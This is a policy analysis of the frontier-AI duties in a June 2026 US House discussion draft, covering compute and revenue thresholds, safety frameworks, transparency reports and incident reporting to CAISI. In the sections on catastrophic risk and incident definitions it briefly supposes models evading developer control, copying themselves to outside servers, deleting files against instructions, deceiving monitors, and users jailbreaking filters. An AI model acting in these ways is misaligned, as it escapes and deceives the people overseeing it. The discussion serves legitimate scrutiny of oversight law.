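# Frontier developer obligations in the Great American AI Act discussion draft

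## What does the Great American AI Act draft propose, and to whom would it apply?

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a proposed United States federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which is bill text that sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing it in Congress. Companies that build the most advanced AI models would have to publish information about their models' risks, report serious safety incidents and, if they are large enough, hire outside auditors. In return, for three years, no state could enforce a law that specifically regulates the development of AI models.

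### Where the draft came from

Four other House members joined the release: Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), presented the draft as a way to gather feedback, and its supporters also described it as provisional. Peters called it "an encouraging first step" and said he wanted to hear from the people it would affect.

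The draft's contents largely reflect a compromise between its sponsors, in which Obernolte accepted binding federal duties and Trahan accepted the block on state laws. Obernolte had supported a 2025 proposal to suspend most state AI laws without putting much in their place. According to the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill that overrode state law. Trahan, who had favoured stronger oversight of AI, wrote that she was persuaded to take part by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

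The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee or pass the House, given opposition from parts of industry and various members of Congress. A separate bill of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, adopted the draft's duties in modified form, so the thresholds below are those of the June draft only.

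The draft runs to 269 pages, with 45 sections in four titles. Title I contains nearly everything that concerns frontier developers, including the block on state laws. The rest of the draft covers AI education and labour-market data, notices of AI-related layoffs, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Outside Title I, Section 311 would require the biggest AI companies to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to AI models for security work, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

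Much of the draft's text comes from earlier legislation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces parts of it to several bipartisan bills. The frontier duties follow three state measures: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois's SB 315, which still awaited the governor's signature when the draft came out. Bullock finds that the drafters took some of the transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Trahan's office says it aims to "federalize" the three measures, which means making their standards national and letting state attorneys general help enforce them.

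Because the draft borrows so heavily, the same word can mean different things in different sections. In the section on state laws, a "developer" is anyone who trains or fine-tunes any AI model, however small. The new duties apply only to "frontier developers", a much narrower group. The block on state law therefore covers many companies that would have no new federal duties.

The block would begin at enactment, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors. The sections containing those duties would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renews them. A large developer that took the full year would therefore be under the framework and audit duties for about two years, while the block would last three.

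### The federal body in charge

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the system. CAISI already tests AI models within the Department of Commerce, but no statute establishes it. The draft would establish it by law, giving the Secretary of Commerce 60 days from enactment to set up the center and another three months to appoint a director.

Most of CAISI's many tasks involve voluntary measures: guidelines, best practices, test methods, and evaluations of American and foreign systems. A few are closer to regulation. CAISI would license the private auditors, called independent verification organizations, that check large developers. It would also receive reports of safety incidents and could refer problems found in audits to the Attorney General. Bullock describes the new role as "quasi-regulatory" and notes that the draft would move CAISI out of the National Institute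 of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory Commerce agency. The Secretary of Commerce would write the rules on publication and incident reporting, and CAISI's director would write those on audits.

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. An authorization sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the funds in a separate spending law, although Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the plan as one to "appropriate" the money. Trahan's office, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, puts CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million. The increase would therefore be a little under sevenfold, though the office calls it an order of magnitude. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers to recover its costs, and the Secretary could pay technical experts above the ordinary civil-service scale,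 up to the Vice President's salary.

Like the duties it would administer, the section that establishes CAISI expires after three years.

### Which models count

Whether the duties would apply to a company depends on which models it has trained and how much it earns. To be covered, a model must first be a foundation model, which Section 101 of the draft defines as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general-purpose output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A system built for one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, would not meet the definition, no matter how much computing was used to train it.

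The draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. It counts both integer and floating-point operations and does not adjust for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on higher-precision numbers.

Engineers have a rule of thumb for estimating the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

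Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and for those only the active part goes into the formula.) Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

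6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

That leaves the model 10 percent short of the threshold. If its developer then spends another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, the total comes to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model crosses the threshold. The definition expressly counts the original run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the model's developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by stopping the first run early and finishing the training later.

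It is less clear when a company becomes a frontier developer. The draft's definition covers a company that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. California's definition, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, also refers to the computing power the developer intends to use, but the draft omits that language. The company in the example might therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of training, because it already plans the later stage, or only when the running total passes 10^26.

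### How many models and companies are over the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models had crossed that threshold, with OpenAI and xAI among the developers, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

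The most useful figure for late 2026 is a projection Epoch AI made in May 2025 from trends in investment, hardware and the number of models released each year. It estimated that about 30 notable models would be above the threshold by the start of 2027, with a cautious scenario of about 10 and an aggressive one of about 80. By 2030 the central projection passes 200, with scenarios from 61 to 528. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028, which implies growth at roughly the same pace.

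Later evidence does not suggest that growth has stalled. Epoch AI's figures, updated on 5 November 2026, still show the computing power used to train frontier language models growing fivefold a year. The largest training run in Epoch AI's public summary is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos used around 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold. That estimate is a back-of-envelope calculation from chip counts, but it is broadly consistent with the growth rate.

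These counts cover separate training runs, and Epoch treats later variants of a model as part of the original. The draft would require developers to publish a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so they would owe more reports than these counts suggest.

The number of companies is much smaller than the number of models, because each company trains several. Epoch's data on who uses the world's AI chips covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. These are the biggest users of computing power, not necessarily the companies that have passed 10^26, but the list gives a rough indication of how many companies are involved. The draft would probably apply at first to a handful of American companies, nearly all of them far above its higher revenue threshold.

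That could change while the law was in force. If the threshold stays fixed while the computing used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, 10^26 will be an ordinary amount within a few years. The draft only partly addresses this. From January 2028, CAISI's director would send Congress yearly recommendations for updating the definitions. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says that the Secretary of Commerce could also update "key statutory definitions" by rule, but the bill text is narrower. It lets the Secretary set criteria for when a change to a model is substantial, but it does not clearly authorize a rule that changes the 10^26 threshold or the revenue thresholds. Those would probably stay the same until Congress acted.

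A threshold based on computing power can also miss dangerous models. California's law uses the same threshold, and the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below it, although CAISI's tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. More efficient training methods would allow more dangerous models to fall below the threshold.

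### Which companies count, and for what

The draft's duties apply only to companies that both train frontier models and meet a revenue test, which has two tiers. A frontier developer is an entity that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, counted the same way, exceeded $500 million.

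The distinction matters because the tiers owe different things.

| Duty | Frontier developer, over $50 million and up to $500 million | Large frontier developer, over $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
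| Avoid knowingly false statements about catastrophic risk in that report | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights, to CAISI within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to law enforcement within 24 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a licensed independent verification organization | No | Yes |
| Pay fees to CAISI, if CAISI sets them | No | Yes |
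| Give maintainers of critical open-source software access to AI models | No | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes, like any employer | Yes, like any employer |

The bill text requires incident reports and transparency reports from every frontier developer, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* interprets it the same way. A company with $60 million in revenue and one frontier model would not need an auditor or a published framework, but it would have to tell CAISI within 15 days if someone stole its weights. Early coverage often did not make this clear. Axios listed incident reporting among the requirements for "large frontier developers", and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) introduced the bill's mandates through the $500 million tier. Trahan's office used the same shorthand in its answers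 to common questions.

There are probably few companies in that middle tier today, which may be why the shorthand caught on. More companies would enter it as the cost of a 10^26-operation training run fell.

The affiliate rule is meant to stop a rich parent company from housing its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. But Section 101 defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this covers a parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it directly. This looks like a drafting mistake that commenters should catch.

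### What the duties are meant to prevent

The frameworks and audits concern only catastrophic risk, and the draft gives that term a fairly tight meaning. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will lead to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives help, beyond what is publicly available, in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
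- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Risks from the federal government's lawful activities do not count, nor do other kinds of harm, such as discrimination or damage to children's mental health, however widespread. Unlike the state laws, the draft does not require the deaths or losses to arise from a single incident, so harm that builds up over many smaller events could qualify.

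The cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model conducts with no meaningful human oversight or intervention. It would probably cover an attack by a criminal who gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work alone, but not one by a skilled team that directs a frontier model at each step, even if the damage ran to billions of dollars. Such a narrow definition is odd, given that fear of AI-enabled hacking led Trahan to negotiate.

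### Companies at the edges

Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but has not yet sold anything. The draft does not define gross revenue, but in ordinary accounting money from investors is not revenue. The laboratory would therefore fall below the $50 million floor and would not be a frontier developer. The draft would not require it to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, or to tell CAISI if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights.

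This is a realistic case. The LessWrong estimate of Mythos's training assumes that about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for three months, which yields 1.3 × 10^27 operations. On the same assumptions, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 15,000 chips for three months, which a start-up with a few billion dollars could easily afford. The test also uses past revenue, so a company that first sells its product in January and takes in $2 billion by December would not be subject to the duties until the next calendar year.

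Trahan's office defends the thresholds as a way to spare start-ups and organizations with few resources. The aim is sensible, but revenue is a poor measure of resources in an industry where companies raise enormous sums before they sell anything. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the state laws use a revenue test only to define large frontier developers, so California already requires a frontier laboratory with little revenue to publish transparency reports and report incidents. To the extent that the draft displaced California's law, such a laboratory would have fewer obligations than it has now. A threshold based on computing expenditure or capital raised would cover these laboratories and still exempt small companies.

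On its face, the draft covers foreign developers as well as American ones. It applies to an "entity", with no requirement that it be American or have an office in the United States, and the revenue test is not limited to American sales. A Chinese or French company with a frontier model and enough revenue would therefore owe the same reports as OpenAI. But American courts usually presume that a federal statute governs only conduct inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and a penalty is hard to collect from a company with no American assets. The duties would probably bind foreign companies that offer their models in the United States and have assets there. For the others, the draft relies on CAISI, which would evaluate foreign competitors' AI systems whether or not the developers cooperated with the reporting rules.

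The draft's frontier provisions contain no exemption for open weights, the learned parameters that some developers publish so that anyone can download and run their models. Trahan's office says the draft spares open-source developers, which is true for most of them because they are too small or use too little computing power to be covered. The draft counts making a model available for others to copy and modify as deploying it, and gives the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. A frontier developer that first offered a model as a paid online service and later published the weights would therefore have to produce a second transparency report, if the change was significant enough to call for an assessment of catastrophic risk.

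The draft leaves unclear whether a company that downloads a frontier model and trains it further becomes a frontier developer. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the company adds a small amount. Section 101 counts the original run towards the total, but does not settle whether the company has "trained" a frontier model by adding to one. The section on state laws treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result, but that definition applies only within that section. If further training does count under Section 101, a medium-sized software firm could become a frontier developer after a few days of fine-tuning. The drafters may not have intended that, and the Secretary's power to make rules on what counts as a substantial modification might not be enough to resolve the question.

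McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) advises that the frontier requirements will not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily operations, because they have not trained a frontier model. A bank that runs its customer service on a commercial chatbot, for example, would not have to publish anything or hire an auditor. Two other parts of the draft would still apply to it. Employers engaged in commerce could not retaliate against workers who report violations of federal law on AI, and employers that must already give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff would have to state in the notice if AI was a substantial factor.

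## What would developers have to publish about their safety practices and models?

Section 111 of the draft contains both publication requirements. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report, and large frontier developers would also have to publish a frontier AI framework.

The reasoning behind these duties comes from California's SB 53. Lawmakers do not yet know which safety practices work, and AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents the law as a response to this problem. In its account, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies verify the claims, and the evidence informs later policy. The draft takes much the same approach, so its value depends heavily on whether outsiders can check anything in the published documents.

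### What goes into a framework

Large developers would have one year from enactment to put a framework on a public website. It would have to apply to each of the company's frontier models and explain how the company does the following:

- sets the risk thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses each model against them
- reviews the results, along with its mitigations, to decide whether to deploy a model and whether to use it inside the company
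- uses third parties to assess how likely models are to exceed the thresholds and how well the mitigations work
- protects unpublished model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer
- manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices
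- uses internal governance to make sure that staff carry out the framework
- decides when to update the framework, and when a change to a model calls for a new transparency report

For biological weapons, for example, a company might set its threshold at the point where a model helps novices complete laboratory tasks they would otherwise fail. It would then run a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not. If the model crossed the threshold, the framework might require stronger filters and tighter security around the weights before release.

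The draft leaves these choices to the company. It sets no thresholds of its own and does not forbid releasing a model that crosses one. But the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model until its filters pass a certain test, releasing it anyway would violate federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Companies therefore take on much more legal risk by making precise promises than by making vague ones.

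The items on internal use matter because a company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before it sells access to anyone. No transparency report would be due during that time, so the framework would be the only public document covering this use. The company would not have to disclose which models it was using.

The list also seems to be missing an item. It requires companies to explain how they review "such mitigation", but no earlier item requires them to explain how they apply mitigations. A court would probably infer that requirement, because the draft's definition of a framework covers protocols to "assess, mitigate, and manage" catastrophic risk, but it would be better to add the missing item.

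### Changing a framework

A large developer would have to review its framework at least once a year, update it if the developer thinks an update is appropriate, and publish any new version. If the developer makes a "material modification", meaning a significant change in how it assesses, mitigates or manages risk, it would have to publish the modified framework, with information about its justification, within 30 days of the change.

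Because the 30 days run from the change, a company could act on a new threshold before publishing it. For example, it could loosen its threshold for hacking ability on 1 March, release a model on 5 March that the old threshold would have blocked, and wait until 31 March to publish the new one. The draft does not specify that the published version stays binding until the company replaces it, so the company could argue that it complied with its framework throughout. A rule that changes take effect only on publication would solve this.

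### What goes into a transparency report

A transparency report covers a single model. It would have to include information on:

- how people can contact the developer
- the model's release date, supported languages and types of output, such as text or images
- its intended use and any general restrictions or conditions
- each assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer conducted under its framework, and the results
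- the extent to which third parties took part in assessing the model
- any other steps the developer took under its framework

The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so a release to a few selected customers would count. Giving a model to outside experts to help develop or assess it would not count as deployment.

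A changed model needs a new report only if the change is a "substantial modification". This means a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, one that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The draft's examples are releasing the model's weights, adding a fine-tuning capability and adding a feature. A feature that lets a chatbot run programs on a user's computer could well qualify, while a new voice for reading answers aloud almost certainly would not. Developers would at first decide for themselves whether a change qualifies, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Secretary of Commerce could set criteria by rule.

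Smaller companies' reports could contain very little about risk. The summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists risk assessments and mitigation steps among the things frontier developers must disclose. However, the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires disclosure only of those carried out under a frontier AI framework, and a developer with $500 million or less in revenue does not need a framework. Such a company could arguably publish a lawful report with only a contact address, a product description and a sentence on whether outsiders had tested the model. The sponsors could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to report any assessments of catastrophic risk it has done, or to state that it has done none.

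Large developers would face a similar gap for up to a year, because the duty to publish transparency reports has no grace period and would start before their frameworks were due. This should matter less, because the leading companies already have frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among those that have published or updated theirs.

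### What companies could leave out, and what they could not misstate

Developers could redact what they publish without prior approval to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They would have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted information for five years.

Some redactions are sensible, because a full account of which pathogen questions a model answered, and how well, could help an attacker. Redactions to protect trade secrets are easier to abuse, because a company could claim that almost any unpublished test method is a trade secret.

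A second redaction rule, in the section on audits, applies only to frameworks. It allows redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary" for a list of similar purposes, and lets companies move sensitive material into a confidential annex. This stricter rule would probably govern frameworks, leaving the looser one for transparency reports, which contain the test results. Large developers would have to show auditors the unredacted material. Smaller developers have no auditor, so in most cases nobody outside the company would see the redacted material. The Secretary could set standards for justifications, and might start by extending the "reasonably necessary" test to transparency reports.

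The draft also forbids developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, about a model's catastrophic risk, their management of that risk, or their compliance with their framework. "False impression" covers statements that are true but misleading. For example, a company could violate this rule by accurately reporting that outside experts tested a model and found no serious problems, but omitting that the experts had only two days and a weaker version of the model.

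The prohibition is narrow in other ways. It applies only to transparency reports, so it does not cover the framework, a blog post or an interview, though other laws, such as the federal ban on deceptive business practices, might. The developer must also know the statement is false, which is hard to prove when one team runs the tests and another writes the report. The draft also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, although a developer could hardly make a statement in good faith if it knew the statement was false.

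### Could a company comply with boilerplate?

A company could meet many of these requirements without revealing much, because the draft mostly requires "information relating to" a practice. It would require a company to publish how it identifies thresholds, but does not clearly require it to publish the thresholds themselves.

Bullock gives xAI as an example of what can happen under SB 53, California's similar law. In Bullock's view, xAI complies by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms, and California has no realistic way to make it match its competitors. (xAI, which makes the Grok models, took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).)

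Bullock was writing about five months after SB 53 took effect, so he was probably judging the framework that xAI last updated on 30 December 2025. That document was thin but not empty. In it, xAI (2025) named several public tests and set two numerical conditions for deploying a model:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
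- The model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The MASK condition is a weak safeguard, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. xAI had used the same condition in an earlier policy. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues dangerous aims of its own. The December framework had no numerical condition for cyberattacks. xAI relied on training its models to refuse plainly criminal requests, and justified this by citing outside testers' finding that the models were less capable than a human professional.

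xAI (2026) has since revised the framework, with effect from 30 June 2026. The new version describes a much fuller process, modelled on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company undertakes to carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It now treats cyberattacks as a core risk and acknowledges that frontier models can give attackers meaningful help.

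But xAI removed both numerical conditions and the names of the tests. The new framework refers to "risk tiers" and thresholds without disclosing what they are. According to the framework, xAI tests its models on benchmarks for loss of control and cyberattacks, and may do so for weapons of mass destruction, but it gives no score that a model must reach. An outsider could have checked whether xAI was following the December version by running MASK on a Grok model, but the June version allows no comparable check. xAI may have had good reasons for dropping a poor test, but the new framework is harder to enforce, even though it covers more ground. Other companies will also be tempted to drop specific promises under any law that enforces such promises without requiring them.

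Leading companies published fuller frameworks than xAI's before American and European deadlines, but the Future of Life Institute found that even these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

The draft's main approach is to let the Secretary of Commerce make rules on the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of what companies publish. Bullock considers this a significant improvement on the state laws. A good rule would require each framework to state every threshold, the tests the company uses, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and who decides what happens next. xAI's June framework would not meet that standard.

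A separate clause lets the Secretary of Commerce make rules on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing, mitigating and managing catastrophic risk. A broad reading would let the department set the thresholds itself, turning a disclosure law into something close to a safety standard. A company would probably challenge such a rule, and courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

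These powers would help only if the department used them quickly. Under the draft, the rules "may" cover minimum quality, and there is no deadline. The department would have to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes a year or more, so companies might publish their first frameworks before any quality rule existed. The rulemaking power would expire three years after enactment. Bullock also doubts that the department would make this a priority, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. He argues that the legal authority would still be worth having in case the politics change, though this argument would be stronger if the authority lasted longer than three years.

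Outside audits would be another check on boilerplate, since auditors would have to judge whether a large developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. California may also require more than it did when Bullock wrote. On 18 November 2026, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

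### Is a report on release day too late?

The deadline for transparency reports would at least stop companies from releasing frontier models with no report. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

But a developer could comply by publishing the report and the model at the same time. If the report showed that the developer had barely tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons, outside experts would learn this only once the model was already available.

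A late warning about a model that runs on the company's own servers is still useful, because the company can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026, for example, the Trump administration used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock describes a government that was apparently caught by surprise and had to scramble, but the order could work because Anthropic controlled the servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, people around the world would have had copies within hours, and no order to the company could have recalled them.

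Simultaneous publication is therefore a particularly poor rule for open weights. The draft could instead follow American merger law, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the deal. A developer would have to send CAISI its transparency report 30 days before first releasing a frontier model's weights.

A waiting period has drawbacks. A month is a long time in this industry, and early publication would reveal a company's plans to its rivals, although a confidential notice would avoid that. A waiting period would also achieve less than it does in merger law, because the draft gives no agency the power to block a release. CAISI could still use the time to test the model, warn other agencies and press the developer to fix a problem. A delay of a few weeks seems a small burden for a developer releasing weights,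 since the release is permanent. The case for a mandatory delay is weaker for hosted models.

According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 already asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before broader release. This helps if developers cooperate, but it gives independent researchers no extra time. The Secretary of Commerce probably could not require earlier publication by rule, because the draft itself allows developers to publish on the day of deployment.

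### Does the report describe the model that people use?

A transparency report is informative only if the company tested the same model that it released. The draft requires the report to cover assessments "with respect to such model", but it requires only identifying details such as the release date, languages and intended use, which two quite different sets of weights could share.

This could cause trouble even if a company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and safety tests take time. A company might test a checkpoint in March, train the model for another month to improve its coding, and release the result in April under the name it used for the tests. The extra training might have made the model better at hacking or less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The draft doesn't require the company to publish anything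 that would reveal the difference, and the rule against false statements would apply only if the company knew its report was misleading.

The same problem can arise after release, because companies often update a model without changing its name. The draft defines a substantial modification as a change in how a developer deploys a model. Under a literal reading, new training that changes the weights but not the product's features might not count, even if it made the model more dangerous. The company would then owe a report only if the updated version counted as a "new" model, a term the draft does not define.

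Publishing a fingerprint of the weights would fix much of this. The standard way to make one is with a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one weight out of 500 billion produces a completely different one. There are about 10^77 possible strings, so the chance that two different models would share one is negligible. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights, so publishing it would not give away a trade secret.

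The company would compute the fingerprint of the exact weights it tested and include it in the transparency report. If the company published the weights, anyone could download them, compute their fingerprint and compare it with the one in the report. If the company kept the weights on its own servers, an auditor would have to make the comparison there.

Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with less precision before they serve it. The compressed model may behave almost identically to the original, but it has a different fingerprint. Companies would therefore also need to keep tamper-evident records that link every version they serve to the version they tested and list each change in between. Software can produce these records automatically, so the added cost should be small.

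Fingerprints would show that a model had changed but not whether the change mattered, so the Secretary would still need to define how much a developer could alter a model before it had to repeat its tests. Fingerprints also wouldn't cover the filters and instructions that surround a model, which a company could weaken without changing the weights. The Secretary could probably require fingerprints in transparency reports under the power to set the reports' form and minimum quality. Checks on a company's servers would have to go into the rules for audits, which cover only large developers.

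## What would developers have to report or provide, to whom and how fast?

Section 111 would require every frontier developer, large or small, to tell the government about each "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. These reports are separate from frameworks and transparency reports, which cover what a company plans to do and what it found before release. For companies too small to need an auditor, incident reports would be the main way the government learns anything the company has not chosen to publish.

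### What counts as a critical safety incident

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists three kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or removal of them
- a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures
- loss of control of a model

The developer must report any one of these, even if it harms nobody. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws differ on this point. The draft's approach makes sense for stolen weights in particular, because a thief might not use them for months, and the developer might never find out what the thief did with them.

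The second item is far too broad. The draft does not define "failure" or "risk-mitigation measures", and does not limit the item to catastrophic risk. Read literally, it covers a single user getting past a company's filter for nerve agent questions with a clever prompt. Users get around chatbots' safeguards all the time, so a company that followed the literal definition might file thousands of reports a year, and CAISI would struggle to find the serious ones. More likely, each company would adopt its own narrower reading. It would be better to limit the item to failures that significantly increase catastrophic risk.

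The draft also doesn't define "loss of control." The term clearly covers a model that copies itself to an outside server and keeps running there. It might also cover a coding agent that deletes a file after its user told it not to.

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the definition also does not mention models that use deception to evade their developer's controls or monitoring. If the deception works, the developer could probably report it as a failure of risk mitigation. But if monitoring detects the deception, then arguably no measure has failed and the developer is still in control, so the incident might not be reportable, even though the government would surely want to know about the attempt.

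More strangely, the list of reportable incidents omits catastrophic harm itself. Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to help build a weapon, and the developer never built a safeguard against that use. Nobody stole the weights, no safeguard failed, and the developer never lost control of the model. The developer could argue that it had nothing to report, even if people died. Adding harm from a catastrophic risk as a fourth reportable incident would fix this.

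### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A developer would have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to CAISI's director. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline would be 24 hours.

Under the draft, the 24-hour report would go to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction over such incident". ArentFox Schiff reports this correctly, but the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office implies that the report goes to CAISI, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads the draft the same way. Law enforcement is a reasonable choice because the police can respond to an emergency and CAISI cannot. But the draft does not name an agency, so a company with a few hours to act would have to work out whether to call the FBI or a local police department that may never have dealt with an AI model.

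The duty to report to CAISI within 15 days applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that once it has told law enforcement about an incident, it does not have to tell CAISI. CAISI would then receive reports of routine failures but not of incidents that threatened lives, and the draft does not require law enforcement to pass anything on. The drafters almost certainly wanted both reports, and they could make that clear by adding a sentence.

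Both deadlines run from when the developer "discovers" the incident. The draft does not specify whether that means the day an engineer notices something odd in the logs or the day an investigation confirms it. The 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is clearer, because its deadline runs from when a company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred. A discovery rule also gives companies that keep poor records more time to report, since they discover incidents later.

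A 15-day deadline is slow for incidents that can unfold in hours. New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act later did. But a longer deadline gives a company time to establish the facts, so the best rule might be a brief notice within 72 hours and a full report after 15 days.

Developers also could not file their 15-day reports at first, because they would have to use a reporting system that did not yet exist. CAISI's director would have 180 days from enactment to set it up, but the Secretary of Commerce could take about five months to appoint a director, leaving roughly one month for the work. The 24-hour duty does not depend on the system and would apply immediately.

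### What the report contains and who sees it

In a report, the developer must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it is associated with the company's internal use of a model. The draft does not specifically require the developer to name the model, identify the cause, list the victims or describe its response. The Secretary of Commerce could add these requirements by rule, under the power to set the "minimum quality" of reports. Developers could amend a report "as necessary", but the draft sets no deadline for correcting errors.

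Inside CAISI, only staff with a specific need to know could see the reports. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive them.

It is less clear whether anyone could obtain an incident report under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The draft exempts audit reports. It also exempts information that companies give CAISI in connection with the center's general duties, and forbids any government from using that information to regulate the company. Incident reports fall under a different section, which has no exemption. CAISI could probably still withhold much of their content under the Act's existing exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. If a court decided that the draft's exemption for general-duties information also covered incident reports, the ban on regulatory use would apply to them too, and a state attorney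 general who received a report might have trouble acting on it.

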